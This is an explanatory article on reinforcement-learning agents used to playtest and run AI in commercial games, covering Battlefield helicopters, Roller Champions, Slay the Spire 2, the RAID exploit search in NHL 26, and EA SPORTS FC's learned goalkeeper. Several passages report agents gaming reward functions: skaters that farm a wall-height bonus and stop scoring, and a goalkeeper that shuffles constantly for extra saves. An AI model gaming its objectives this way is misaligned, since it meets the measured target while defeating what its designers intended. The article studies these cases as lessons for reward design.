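When the team ran the game faster than normal to collect more experience per hour, parked helicopters fell through the ground at the start of the session. Gillberg and colleagues attribute this to the physics engine, which is prone to failing at high speed, especially when it checks collisions. Such failures are commonly caused by the engine checking positions only at intervals. If too much simulated time passes between two checks, an object can be above the ground at one and below it at the next. An automatic height check would have reported a bug,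 even though players do not run the game at that speed.

Some problems arose when rewards depended on information missing from the agent's observations. Suppose an agent loses a point whenever it hits the ground, but its observations don't include its height. It loses a point if it descends from one metre up but not from a hundred, although the network receives the same input in both cases. The penalty then seems random and can undo earlier training. The remedy was to make sure that every reward had an observation that could account for it, such as the distance to the ground. Gillberg and colleagues would rather include too many observations than too few, though each one adds processing time.

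The team also had trouble explaining what the agents did. When a scripted bot stops in the wrong place, a programmer can trace the decision to a rule, but a neural network has no such rule to look up. If a helicopter gets stuck hovering beside a tower, the cause may be a fault in the map or a weakness in the agent's policy, and the tester needs to know which before reporting a bug. Three years later, Sestini and colleagues still described methods for evaluating the behaviour of learned game characters as underexplored.

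Gillberg and colleagues' main advice is to use RL only where scripts fall short and to look for those cases early in development, when the game is still easy to change to support training. They also note that most game developers lack the expertise to write good reward functions. If a test team needs a machine-learning specialist for every new behaviour, learned agents create a maintenance problem of their own.

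### No count of bugs

Gillberg and colleagues describe how they connected the two systems, and mainly found that this was possible but difficult. They don't report how many bugs were found, how much coverage improved, or how often the agents reached their destinations. Sestini and colleagues later wrote that EA had used RL agents in production to test *Battlefield* releases, but their source is Gillberg and colleagues' 2023 paper. The project is therefore good evidence of how difficult it is to add a learned agent to a production system, but weak evidence of how much the agent helps.

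It also lacked a comparison with a better hand-written pilot. Work on AutoPlayers' ground vehicles from the same year shows why that matters. In *Efficient Ground Vehicle Path Following in Game AI*, de Schaetzen and Sestini (2023) rewrote the driving code for *Battlefield 2042* without any learning. The old code relied on rules of thumb that worked poorly for some vehicles and terrain. Vehicles that get stuck too often spoil a test because the data no longer resembles real play.

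The new code estimates how sharply the path bends ahead and sets the speed accordingly:

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{a\,g}{\kappa}}$$

Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $\kappa$ is the sharpness of the bend (1 divided by its radius) and $a$ is a setting for how hard the vehicle may corner. With the researchers' value of 0.4 for $a$, the target speed on a bend with a 10-metre radius is about 6 metres per second. On gentle bends it rises to a limit of 10.

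De Schaetzen and Sestini tested the old and new driving code with six vehicles on ten difficult paths. The vehicles got stuck 56 times with the old code and 17 times with the new code. Tuning the new code's settings for each vehicle reduced that to 11. In five-minute matches with 64 bots, the average driving time between stuck events rose from 60 to 131 seconds.

A helicopter is harder to control than a tank, so an equally simple fix might not have worked for aircraft, which De Schaetzen and Sestini left for future work. But their result came from a short formula that a programmer can read and adjust when the game changes. A studio would do well to try something similar before training a network.

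### Retraining when the rules change

Ubisoft's *Roller Champions* shows more clearly how long retraining takes. In this skating game, two teams of three race around an oval arena, and a team must carry the ball past a series of checkpoints before it can score. *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (Iskander, Alonso and colleagues, 2020) describes agents trained with PPO, mainly by playing against each other. They were meant to be practice opponents and to replace players who lost their connection, rather than to playtest the game, but they had to keep up with the same kind of changes.

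Producing a new model after a change to the rules or the balance took one to four days. Training ran at about 1 million steps an hour. At 12 million steps the agents still tended to clump together, and at 30 million they coordinated their play. Ubisoft often preferred a model from 30 to 40 million steps, because further training made the agents more predictable. The paper appeared about 17 months before the game, which Xbox's store page for *Roller Champions* lists as released on 25 May 2022. The one-to-four-day figure therefore describes a game in development, before millions of matches could test the agents.

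Several choices made the training quick. The agents received positions and speeds directly from the game, used a small network, and steered by simple directions, such as clockwise, up the outer wall or towards the ball. Learning had taken impractically long when Iskander and colleagues let the agents steer by ordinary coordinates. The simple directions would be a drawback in playtesting, though, because an agent that can only head for the ball or the wall may never try the odd angle that exposes a gap.

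Ubisoft could also run *Roller Champions* faster than normal without the trouble EA had. The game's logic advanced in fixed time steps, so speeding up the simulation did not make it less accurate.

Unexplained rewards were a problem here too. All three teammates received the same reward, so an agent could be rewarded for something a teammate had done and associate the reward with its own unrelated action. Iskander and colleagues call this superstition, and they reduced it by learning from larger batches of experience and blocking actions that were impossible at that moment. Before they added the block, training with penalties eventually produced agents that did nothing.

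The agents received a small reward for each checkpoint and 2 for each point scored. The team also wanted them to skate on the walls, so it added a reward of up to 0.003 per step for the player with the ball, depending on how high on the wall they were. The agents learned to collect this reward and stopped trying to score. About 670 steps at the top of the wall gave as much reward as a one-point goal, and a goal would have ended the training episode and, with it, the wall reward. An extra reward for passing failed in the same way. When the team went back to the original reward, the agents learned both wall-skating and coordinated passing because these helped them win.

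The agents also found weaknesses in the rules. In earlier models, teammates skated together throughout the match, and Iskander and colleagues suspected that the speed bonus for following another player was too strong. Ubisoft later reduced the bonus. The agents also used an early version of the dodge move to reverse direction abruptly, which was difficult with the normal controls. The move now only shifts a player sideways.

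*A Continual Offline Reinforcement Learning Benchmark for Navigation Tasks* (Kobanda, Maillard and Portelas, 2025), from Ubisoft and the French research institute Inria, provides 16 mazes for comparing alternatives to training from scratch after every change. The mazes differ in details such as which doors are open, and an earlier layout may come back later in the sequence. A studio can keep a separate policy for each layout, which prevents forgetting but takes more storage with each new one. It can keep training a single policy, which saves space but risks catastrophic forgetting. Or it can store all the old recordings and train on old and new ones together, if it has the space and privacy rules permit.

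Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, measured how real game updates affect a trained agent. They trained agents with PPO on the card game *Slay the Spire 2* and followed them through two of the developer's updates. They could undo each rule change separately to see how much it had hurt the agents' performance.

The first update changed 57 cards, 69 relics (items with lasting effects) and 35 monsters, and it lowered the agents' win rates by up to 10 percentage points. For the worst-affected character, nearly all of the loss came from one card. Three to five hours of further training recovered the loss, and the agent still played the old version as well as before. The second update changed 40 of another character's cards, and that character's win rate fell from 55% to 21%. After 300 million more decisions, the agent had regained only 10 of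 the 34 points. Retraining time therefore depends less on how many changes an update makes than on whether the agent relied on one of the changed rules or on many.

The agent recovered from the first update by dropping the weakened card. When Wang and colleagues restored the card's original rule, the agent had 156 chances to take it and never did. It needed another 400 to 500 million decisions before it chose the card about half as often as it once had. A playtesting agent that did the same could stop using a feature after one update and then miss a crash that the next update introduced in that feature, even while its win rate looked normal. Wang and colleagues got their agent to use another group of neglected cards by forcing it to take them in half of its training games. In a system like AutoPlayers, a tester could write an objective that uses the feature in every test run.

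## NHL 26: finding many ways to beat the goalie AI

Gillberg and colleagues' helicopter project did not establish how much a learned agent finds in a commercial game. EA's work on the ice hockey game *NHL 26* gives a partial answer, because the game's developers could compare the agents' results with exploits that human testers had already found. Florian Fuchs and colleagues at EA describe the work in *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (July 2026).

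The tests targeted the goalie AI, the code that controls the goalkeeper when no person does. Playtesters look for tricks that beat this goalie far too often, and must look again whenever the developers change it. In earlier games in the series, according to EA Sports' *NHL 26 Gameplay Deep Dive* (2025), a quick switch from forehand to backhand, or a pass across the goalmouth, "could break the system too easily". For *NHL 26*, the developers overhauled how goalies move, added more than 80 save animations and let a goalie break off one save to start another. Any of these changes could stop an old trick from working or make a new one possible.

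EA Sports kept changing the goalies after release. According to the October patch notes (EA Sports, *NHL 26*, 2025), goalies now seal the post better against slow pucks and fail less often to drop to the ice. In December EA Sports improved their reactions to shots from sharp angles. For the next game, EA Sports says in its *NHL 27 Gameplay & Presentation Blog* (2026) that goalies will read the play earlier at the higher difficulty levels, which should make slow shots and passes across the goalmouth "far less exploitable". None of these announcements mentions the learned agents, but they show how often the goalies need to be retested.

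### One attacker against one goalie

The agent controls one forward, an attacking player, who starts near the centre line and tries to score, with no teammates or defenders. EA's developers designed the goalie's behaviour by hand, unlike the football goalkeeper in Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues' *Human-Like Goalkeeping in a Realistic Football Simulation* (2026), which is a learned agent.

At each decision the agent receives the position, speed and orientation of the puck, the net and the goalie relative to the player it controls, along with its last eight actions. It earns a reward for every goal but, unlike the agents on EA's test maps, none for coverage. Goals are rare at the start of training, so Fuchs and colleagues added smaller rewards for moving the puck closer to the net and for taking promising shots, based on the game's own estimate of each shot's chance of scoring.

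The agent has the same kinds of input as a player with a controller, because a trick that no person could perform would be of little use to a playtester. It has two sticks, one for skating and one for moving the hockey stick, and five buttons for dekes, which are feints that draw the goalie out of position. It can press only one button at a time and acts only once every five frames, which would be twelve actions a second at 60 frames per second.

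The sticks also respond gradually, through an exponential moving average with a smoothing factor of 0.2. In the usual form of this calculation, each new stick position is 20% of the position the agent chooses and 80% of the previous position. If the stick is fully left, at −1, and the agent keeps choosing fully right, at +1, the stick moves to −0.6, then −0.28, then −0.02. It crosses the centre only on the fourth action, which at 60 frames per second comes a quarter of a second after the first.

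These limits make superhuman play harder but do not rule it out. The agent receives exact speeds that a person has to judge by eye. The smoothing applies to the sticks, not the buttons, so the agent can start a deke within five frames of the goalie's move. People generally need at least a fifth of a second to react to something they see.

Precision matters as well as speed. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an expert player of the racing game said they could technically follow the learned driver's path around the track, but expected to touch the wall in 999 of 1,000 attempts. A way to beat the hockey goalie that left so little margin for error would rarely affect online matches.

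### Twenty runs and two ways to score

Fuchs and colleagues first tried ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained 20 agents separately, each with a different random seed, which changes both the initial network and the random events in the game. Training one agent took between 16 and 152 minutes.

Nine of the agents learned a snapshot, a quick shot with little backswing, from the left side of the goal. The other eleven learned a backhand shot from the right side. All twenty had the same reward, and these two strategies evidently earned the most.

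For a tester, this is a poor result from 20 runs. Suppose the snapshot scores 85% of the time and a third trick scores 60% (invented figures). An agent that finds the third trick early may use it for a while, but training will shift it towards the snapshot once it finds that too. The studio wants to know about both, since a trick that works 60% of the time could still spoil a match.

Developers could fix the first two weaknesses and train again, but every new discovery would have to wait for a programmer to fix the previous ones. This approach doesn't work at all if the designers consider the snap shot a good way to score. They would then have to write a reward that separates wanted from unwanted goals before seeing the unwanted ones.

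### How RAID withdraws the reward

Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery, or RAID, trains one agent after another and stops paying for what earlier agents have already found. It describes a strategy by two things: the type of shot and the place the shot came from. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Begin with a list of known strategies, which is normally empty.
2. Train a new agent from scratch. Stop when it scores on 90% of its attempts, or when it has not improved for 50,000 training steps.
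3. Take the best saved version of the agent and let it play until it has scored 100 goals. Record the average position of those shots and the most common shot type.
4. Add this strategy to the list, unless the agent scores on fewer than 10% of its attempts.
5. Train the next agent, giving it no reward for a strategy that resembles one on the list. Repeat for as many rounds as the tester has asked for.

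Two strategies resemble each other if they use the same type of shot from places no more than 2 metres apart. In round $i$, the reward for a strategy $z$ is therefore

$$r_i(z) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the list holds the same shot type within 2 m} \\ r_{\text{base}}(z) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $r_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary reward from the first experiment.

To see the rule at work, measure positions in metres, first to the right of the goal's centre and then out from the goal line. Suppose the first agent ends up taking snapshots from around (−3, 4), which is 3 metres to the left and 4 metres out. During the second round, the new agent scores with three different shots:

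| Shot | Type | Position | Distance from (−3, 4) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Snapshot | (−2, 5) | 1.4 m | None |
| B | Backhand | (−2, 5) | 1.4 m | Full, because the type is new |
| C | Snapshot | (0, 5) | 3.2 m | Full, because the place is new |

The second agent may still score with shot A, but training no longer reinforces that shot. If B, the backhand, works better than C, the agent will settle on B, and RAID will add it to the list. In the third round, neither A nor B earns any reward, while C still earns the full reward.

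The 2-metre radius came from the hockey team's feedback. A playtester who finds the results too similar can raise it to 4 metres, which in this example would also rule out C. Testers can also start with their own list of scoring methods the designers approve of or exploits the studio knows about but cannot fix yet.

However, with a description this short, two tricks that use different feints but end with the same type of shot from the same place count as one. If the first agent finds a version that scores 30% of the time, that version goes on the list, and later agents have no reason to look for one that scores 80%.

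### Why train the agents one at a time

Other methods train a varied group of agents simultaneously. Fuchs and colleagues mainly contrast their method with the one in *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (2022), which rewards each policy for visiting different situations from the others while requiring every policy to stay close to the best achievable reward. In DOMiNO, what counts as different keeps shifting during training because the other policies are still changing, whereas in RAID the list stays fixed until the current agent has finished. The two methods also give the tester different settings. DOMiNO's is a share of the maximum reward, which is hard to translate into places on the ice.

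Training in parallel also does not guarantee variety. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) tested DOMiNO on four robot tasks, including pushing a cube and navigating a maze, and it explored too little to find many distinct solutions. They argue that rewarding agents for being different has no effect if they rarely come across an alternative.

The same objection applies to RAID. Withdrawing the reward makes the old solution worthless but doesn't guide the agent toward a new one. RAID uses Soft Actor-Critic partly because the algorithm, besides reusing old experience, encourages the agent to keep its actions varied. Braun and colleagues instead search for varied sequences of movements first, then train the agents from those.

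A closer relative of RAID appeared four years earlier. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization*, also trained policies one after another and withheld the task reward from attempts that were too similar to earlier ones. They measured similarity by asking how likely an earlier policy $\pi_j$ was to choose the same actions:

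$$-\sum_t \log \pi_j(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's action at step $t$ and $s_t$ is the situation in which the agent took it. For an attempt of 20 actions, the sum is about 2 if the old policy would have chosen each action with a probability of 0.9, and about 46 if that probability was 0.1. Attempts whose sum is below a chosen threshold earn only a bonus for behaving differently.

On a difficult map in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, this method produced six visibly different ways to win in six rounds. It needs no knowledge of the game, which is an advantage over RAID. But Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding unlikely actions may encourage changes that viewers wouldn't notice. A playtester would also struggle to choose between thresholds of 20 and 30, whereas anyone who knows hockey can picture 2 metres on the ice.

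### What the runs found

Fuchs and colleagues ran RAID twice on a single PC. The shorter run completed 10 rounds in 14 hours and the longer one 30 rounds in 48 hours. Within 10 rounds, each run had found both strategies from the first experiment and eight more.

The agents' strategies differed in more than where they took the shot. Two strategies from the longer run ended at almost the same spot, one with a backhand and one with a snapshot, and the agents skated to it from opposite sides. RAID does not directly reward a different approach path, but the agents needed one to make the other type of shot work.

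Later rounds of the longer run succeeded less often. All of the first ten rounds found a strategy that passed the 10% cut-off, but only six of the next nine and three of the last eleven did, for a total of 19 strategies and 11 failed rounds. If every round took equally long, the last three strategies took nearly 18 hours to find, longer than the first ten combined.

A round can fail even when there are still ways to beat the goalie, because an agent can get stuck on a weak strategy when a better one exists nearby. RAID therefore leaves weak strategies off the list, so that later agents can try the same place again. The rising failure rate is a good reason to stop a search that now takes a lot of compute, but it is only weak evidence that the goalie has no exploitable flaws left.

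The most useful result came after the first RAID run, when the hockey developers looked at the strategies and recognised six as exploits that human playtesters had already found. The researchers had used an outdated development build that still had those weaknesses.

These strategies, which testers had needed hours-long sessions to find by hand, are still a fairer test than the planted bugs on EA's maps. The six matches also show that these particular strategies are within human reach.

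But the result does not give a detection rate, because Fuchs and colleagues do not report how many exploits the playtesters had found in total. Matching six would be impressive if the playtesters had found seven, but much less so if they had found forty. The paper does not report any exploit that was new to the developers. It also withholds which strategies matched, to avoid helping players cheat, so outsiders cannot judge how close the matches were.

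Learned attackers can find flaws that people have missed, at least in the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes attackers trained to beat KataGo, a program that many enthusiasts and professionals had used since 2019. They won by exploiting blind spots that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited before, rather than by playing Go well. EA would need a similar result on a current build to show that RAID adds to what its testers already find.

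### Goals without a shot

Some agents scored without shooting. The researchers had not expected this, and their code recorded a strategy only when the agent had shot the puck. The strategy behind such a goal could therefore go unrecorded, and later agents could keep earning the full reward for the same trick. RAID now uses the puck's last position before the goal when there was no shot.

The fault was in the test harness. The agent had not cheated its reward, because the game really did count the goals. The harness defined a scoring strategy by the shots its developers expected to see, but an exploit is likely to be something they did not expect. A simple check would have caught the fault by flagging a problem with the record whenever an agent had scored 100 goals and the list had no new entry.

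### An agent that shot from two places

The eighth agent in the shorter run took wrist shots from one of two places, depending on where it had started. RAID recorded only the average position, and the agent took about a third of its shots more than 2 metres from there. Later agents could therefore still earn the full reward for those shots, although RAID had supposedly dealt with that strategy.

For example, suppose an agent scores two-thirds of its goals from one spot and the other third from a spot 4.5 metres away. The average scoring position is then 1.5 metres from the first spot and 3 metres from the second, so the exclusion zone covers the first spot but misses the second.

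If the agent scores equally often from the two spots, the average position of its goals is 2.25 metres from each, and the zone covers neither. The next agent could learn the same behaviour and earn the full reward. Worse, the zone covers a patch of ice between the spots from which nobody has shot, so a real weakness there could go unexamined.

The researchers have also seen agents switch between two types of shot, and only the more common type goes on the list. They suggest clustering the shots into groups so that RAID could record one strategy for each. Until it does, a tester can catch the problem by plotting all 100 shots instead of relying on the average.

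### Why a second run cannot certify a fix

If a programmer changes the goalie to stop an exploit and runs RAID again, the exploit's absence from the results doesn't prove that the change worked. The two runs used the same goalie and found mostly similar strategies, but the eighth strategy of each run was missing from the other.

Suppose, for illustration, that a run has a 70% chance of finding a certain exploit, since two runs are too few to estimate the real figure. Even if a fix does nothing, a new run will miss the exploit 30% of the time. Three new runs would all miss it only about 3% of the time, but at 14 hours each they would take 42 hours. A fix that only makes the exploit harder would also lower the 70%, because agents would be more likely to settle on something else first.

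Testers could check a fix more reliably by starting the new run with every known strategy on the list except the one they are checking, because the agent would be less likely to settle on another known strategy. If the agent found the exploit again, the fix would clearly have failed. Not finding it would be somewhat stronger evidence than before that the fix worked, but would not prove it.

Replaying the old agent against the new goalie is also unreliable, even though it seems like a more direct test, because any change to the game can make a trained policy play worse. If the new goalie moves a few frames later than the old one, the agent may mistime its shots and miss, while a human player would adjust after a few tries and keep scoring.

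*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading it can be to test a fix only against the original attack. That attack on KataGo relied on ring-shaped groups of stones, whose danger the program misjudged. After KataGo's developer added examples of such positions to its training, the original attacker won no games. The researchers then trained the same attacker further against the improved program, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. Its win rate rose to 92%, using a slight variant of the original attack.

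In another experiment, the attacker and defender took turns improving for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. But a new attacker, trained separately with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games when the defender used a moderate amount of search.

For a hockey studio, this suggests training the old agent a little further against the new goalie before concluding anything from its failure. Fuchs and colleagues do not report trying that. They leave the check to playtesters, who imitate the strategy by hand. Playtesters can vary the timing and angle as players will, and they also learn whether the trick is practical with a controller, which more RAID runs would not reveal.

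### Deciding which goals are exploits

RAID leaves the test oracle problem unsolved. Somebody who knows the game still has to watch each strategy and decide whether it is an exploit, because a high scoring rate is not enough to show that it is. EA Sports gives two examples of such decisions from other parts of *NHL 26*. Its developers penalised repeated use of a control for turning to face the puck, because in the previous game this was becoming the dominant way to carry the puck up the ice. They also weakened a hip check because players were skating straight at an opponent and spinning round at the last moment, which was not how the developers had meant the move to work. The first decision depends on how often real players use a tactic and the second on what the designers intended, and RAID's score measures neither.

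The test also leaves out parts of a real match. On an otherwise empty rink, a forward can take a long detour to reach the perfect spot, which a defender might never allow. A lone forward also has nobody to pass to, so RAID currently cannot find weaknesses that involve a pass across the goalmouth, although EA's developers named these as a problem in earlier games. Fuchs and colleagues leave multiplayer situations to future work. Testers would first have to decide what makes two strategies involving several players similar.

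## EA SPORTS FC: a learned goalkeeper that players try to exploit

In EA's hockey tests, a learned attacker looked for weaknesses in a goalie that programmers had written by hand. In the football game *EA SPORTS FC 26*, the computer-controlled goalkeeper relies partly on a learned agent, and players look for its weaknesses. An earlier game in the series, *FC 24*, peaked at 21 million weekly users, according to Sestini and colleagues.

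The goalkeeper is meant to play well in the finished game, so it is not a playtesting agent. But EA has to test it before release and fix it when somebody finds a trick that beats it. Sestini and colleagues' *Human-Like Goalkeeping* describes how they trained and tested it, and their *Augmenting Game AI* describes what the developers needed from it in production.

### Replacing only the positioning

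A finite state machine decided where the old goalkeeper stood. It had a fixed set of states, such as positioning and saving, and rules for switching between them. The positioning state contained a second state machine, with states for situations such as closing the angle on a striker. Sestini and colleagues describe three problems with this design in *Augmenting Game AI*. Players could see the sudden switches between states, which made the movement less realistic. The code had become large and hard to maintain, and the goalkeeper did not perform well enough.

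EA replaced only this positioning system, much as it had replaced only the flying in *Battlefield 2042*. At each decision, the learned policy chooses where the goalkeeper should move and how fast, and the existing code still makes the saves.

The policy receives 110 numbers describing the goalkeeper's own movement, its position relative to the ball and the goal, and the five opponents and four teammates closest to the goal. Adding more players made little difference in early experiments.

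Sestini and colleagues ran their experiments in *FC 25* and wrote that the latest release (*FC 26*) had adopted the method. Sabatino, Navarro and Caleffi (2025), in *EA SPORTS FC 26*, announced the learned positioning as a new feature of that game, and EA (2026) described it again in an article the following March.

The finished game limits the agent further. Sabatino and colleagues told players that it is active only in certain situations, which they did not list, and never during a save or a catch. It also runs only on PC and the newer consoles. So when a goalkeeper in *FC 26* lets in an easy shot, either the learned policy or the hand-written code around it may be at fault, and players cannot tell which.

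### What a professional goalkeeper taught it

EA wanted a goalkeeper that behaves like a human professional rather than the best possible one. In *Augmenting Game AI*, Sestini and colleagues call this goal "authenticity" and argue that a superhuman opponent can frustrate players. Authenticity is harder to train for than winning because the game has no measure of it comparable to a count of saves.

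The team therefore consulted a professional goalkeeper, who described situations that come up in real training sessions. The researchers turned these into short scenarios in the game, asked how a real goalkeeper would act in each, and built the reward function from the answers. They kept these first scenarios simple so that they could train an agent quickly, look at its behaviour and adjust the reward.

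The resulting reward function gives the agent a reward for catching or deflecting the ball and a smaller, continuous one for staying near the middle line, which runs from the ball to the centre of the goal. The agent loses reward for restless movement.

A goalkeeper on the middle line protects both sides of the goal equally. If the ball is 16 metres straight in front of a standard goal, which is 7.32 metres wide, a shot at either post passes 3.66 metres to the side of a goalkeeper on the goal line. If the goalkeeper comes 4 metres forward along the middle line, the same shot passes only about 2.75 metres to the side. Coming forward also leaves less time to react and more room for a lob, so the agent still has to learn when to do it.

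The agent needs a penalty for restless movement because, unlike a human goalkeeper, it never tires. It can keep adjusting its position throughout a match, and doing so saves more shots. Sestini and colleagues found it fairly easy to train an agent that beat the old goalkeeper this way, but its twitchy movement was not believable and made it less fun to play against. The professional's advice persuaded them that smooth movement mattered more than a few extra saves.

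EA has not published its real numbers, so the ones in this example are invented. If a save is worth 1 point and constant shuffling raises the chance of a save from 70% to 73%, shuffling adds an average of 0.03 points per shot, so training without a penalty favours it. With a penalty of 0.05 points per shot for shuffling, the agent scores higher by standing still until it has a reason to move. Too large a penalty would also discourage useful movement, as Ubisoft found when its penalised skaters in *Roller Champions* ended up doing nothing.

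The extra saves from shuffling counted under the game's rules. The reward had left out something the designers cared about, and they noticed only because they watched the agent play. Even with the penalty, the finished agent moved less smoothly than the old goalkeeper.

### Training a goalkeeper overnight

A full match gives a goalkeeper few important moments to learn from, so the researchers trained the agent only on scenarios, in three phases. The first phase had 11 scenarios, including one where the ball rolled slowly away from the goal while the only striker stood still. The second had 18, including corners and pairs of attackers who could pass to each other. The third had 25, including a seven-a-side match between the game's best attackers and its worst defenders. The agent moved to the next phase once its average success rate reached 90%. Each new phase kept some earlier scenarios so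 the agent would not forget them.

Training was slow because the agent had to learn in the real game, where it would work alongside the existing code. Even with simplified graphics and five copies of the game running on one machine, data came in so slowly that a run with ordinary Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) took two to four days. The developers wanted to start a run at the end of the working day and have a new goalkeeper the next morning.

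The change that helped most was resetting the agent's networks to random values after every 100,000 updates. The training program kept the record of the agent's past play and trained the new networks on it for 6,400 updates before they played again. During long training, a network can lose some of its ability to learn and get stuck on a mediocre strategy. A fresh network can learn from the old experience without having that problem. The agent's results dropped after each reset and then recovered.

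To give the agent a head start, the researchers also trained it on recordings of the goalkeeper AI it would replace. In each phase, they recorded 1,000 episodes of the old AI and drew half of every training batch from them. They removed the recordings at the phase's first reset, because copying the old goalkeeper for longer could have limited the agent's performance.

The researchers removed the changes one at a time to check what each contributed. Removing the resets, along with the more frequent updates that went with them, hurt the results most. Without the old AI's recordings, the agent started more slowly but ended up about as good. Training only on the hardest phase also gave similar final results, but they varied more from run to run.

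*Augmenting Game AI* reports that these changes cut a run from up to four days to about 12 hours. *Human-Like Goalkeeping* reports 18 to 24 hours, on a machine running four copies of the game instead of five. That is still much shorter than four days, but too long for a run to finish overnight.

The finished policy also had to run on a player's console. The developers allowed it 200 microseconds per decision, including the time to collect observations from the game. Sestini and colleagues used a network with about 300,000 parameters, which took 170 microseconds on the slowest configuration they tested, or about 1% of the time available for one frame at 60 frames per second.

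### More saves, but fewer passed tests

EA evaluated the goalkeeper with an automatic shooting test, human opponents and a suite of tests written by experts. The table also includes its results in the last training phase, which favour the learned agent because it had practised those scenarios.

| Test | Learned goalkeeper | Old goalkeeper | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in the last training phase | 90.0% | 82.6% | +7.4 |
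| Saves in the automatic test | 73.46% | 65.58% | +7.88 |
| Saves against an experienced player | 54.12% | 48.27% | +5.85 |
| Goals conceded to that player | 25.25% | 29.10% | −3.85 |
| Expert-written tests passed | 91.5% | 94.0% | −2.5 |

The automatic test is the best evidence that the learned goalkeeper stops more shots. A striker took 2,000 shots of varying power, type and target in a scenario that the researchers had not used for training. They repeated this for agents from five separate training runs. The agents' save rates differed much less from each other than from the old goalkeeper's.

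Sestini and colleagues summarise the improvement as 10% in the abstract and as "almost 10 percentage points" in the text, and EA repeats the 10%. The gap in the automatic test is 7.88 percentage points, or about eight more saves per 100 shots, which is a 12% increase on the old goalkeeper's 65.58%. Against the human player, the gap is only 5.85 points, but the relative increase is also about 12%. So 10% is roughly right as a relative improvement but too high as a number of percentage points.

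The human player's 400 games were short passages of seven-a-side play, each ending with a goal, a catch or the ball going out. The researchers picked one of the two goalkeepers at random for each game and did not tell the player which. This prevented the player's expectations from affecting the result, but only one person was tested. Even if each goalkeeper had played all 400 games, chance alone would produce a gap of 3.85 points or more in goals conceded about one time in five. The result agrees with the automatic test but would not be convincing on its own.

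The expert-written suite has 344 tests, each of which starts from a fixed situation and checks for a particular response. For example, when a striker threatens the right post, the goalkeeper must move towards that post. The old goalkeeper passed about 323 tests and the learned one about 315.

Sestini and colleagues point out that EA originally wrote the suite for the old goalkeeper, which favors that goalkeeper. The tests can also fail a goalkeeper that would have made the save in another way. However, they record what the designers wanted in situations they considered important, and a higher save rate elsewhere does not make up for getting one of those situations wrong. Testers add a test for each new problem they find, so the suite also serves as a regression test for retrained goalkeepers.

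The researchers also relied on people's opinions because none of these numbers measures authenticity. The human player called the learned goalkeeper's movement "much more realistic" and enjoyed playing against it more. One-on-one chances and passes across the box were "no longer guaranteed goals". A professional goalkeeper who watched the agent praised it for moving forward as a striker entered the box, where the old goalkeeper had stayed back. The professional also liked that the agent stood on the middle line against a long shot, while the old goalkeeper had covered the near post and left room at the far one.

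These opinions come from very few people, and the professional whose advice had shaped the reward would probably like the result. A blind comparison with many ordinary players would better test whether the goalkeeper looks human to them.

### Repairing one weakness and causing another

Testers found situations that the trained goalkeeper handled badly, and EA needed a way to correct these failures without repeating the whole training run. The researchers build a scenario from one such failure and train new networks on it. Half of every training batch comes from that scenario and half from the stored experience of earlier training. When the repair is finished, they add the new experience to the store for use in the next repair.

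The fixed half-and-half mix keeps old samples from crowding out new ones. With 600,000 old samples and 10,000 new ones in the store, a random batch would average less than 2% new samples. When Sestini and colleagues drew batches at random from a shared store, the agent learned more slowly and performed worse.

They tried the method on three failed scenarios, chosen because they were especially hard. They repaired the scenarios one after another, with 200,000 training steps each instead of the 600,000 in the main run. The table shows the success rate in each scenario before any repairs and after each repair.

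| Scenario | Original agent | After repair 1 | After repair 2 | After repair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last training phase | 90.0% | 88.0% | 88.4% | 88.6% |
| Failed scenario 1 | 28.4% | 77.6% | 70.4% | 69.0% |
| Failed scenario 2 | 13.8% | 0.1% | 60.4% | 49.2% |
| Failed scenario 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.0% |
| Average | 33.0% | 41.4% | 54.8% | 55.2% |

The first repair raised the agent's success rate in scenario 1 from 28.4% to 77.6%, but lowered it in scenario 2 from 13.8% to 0.1%. A tester who checked only the reported fault would have missed the drop in scenario 2.

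The second repair raised scenario 2 to 60.4% but lowered scenario 1 by about 7 points. The third raised scenario 3 from 0.1% to 14.0%, which Sestini and colleagues consider close to the best possible result in such a difficult situation, but it lowered scenario 2 by 11 points. The average rose by only 0.4 points. That average counts all scenarios equally, so whether the third repair was worth making depends on how often each situation comes up in real matches.

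Sestini and colleagues suggest catastrophic forgetting as one possible cause of these losses. Because each repair starts with new networks, the goalkeeper keeps an earlier skill only if it relearns it from the stored experience. During the first repair, that experience came from the original training and probably included little that was relevant to scenario 2. A single policy also has to handle every situation, and the best response to one may be wrong for another that the network treats as similar.

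Performance on the last training phase fell by only about 2 points in the first repair and stayed close to that level, so it did not collapse. But the published results do not show how the repaired goalkeeper did on the 344 expert-written tests, which would have shown whether it got worse in other situations. The risk of forgetting grows with every repair, so a studio that repairs a policy repeatedly would eventually do better to retrain it from scratch with the failed scenarios added to the main training.

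### When players find the weakness

Fixing exploits quickly matters more after release, because players can keep repeating a reliable way of scoring in competitive matches. The developers therefore wanted to fix a player-found exploit in about four hours. *Augmenting Game AI* reports that the method takes two to four hours, depending on the exploit, while *Human-Like Goalkeeping* reports three to six. Neither paper gives an example of EA using the method to fix an exploit that players found in the released goalkeeper.

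Players do find weaknesses in EA's goalkeepers, but EA's updates don't show that the learned part causes them. In December 2025, after player complaints and its own data pointed to a problem, EA fixed goalkeepers in *FC 26* that sometimes reacted poorly to first-time shots, which an attacker takes without controlling the ball first (EA, 2025). The same update greatly slowed goalkeepers when a person moves them manually in open play. EA thought the way players relied on this control felt inauthentic, which was also why it had penalised its agent's restless movement.

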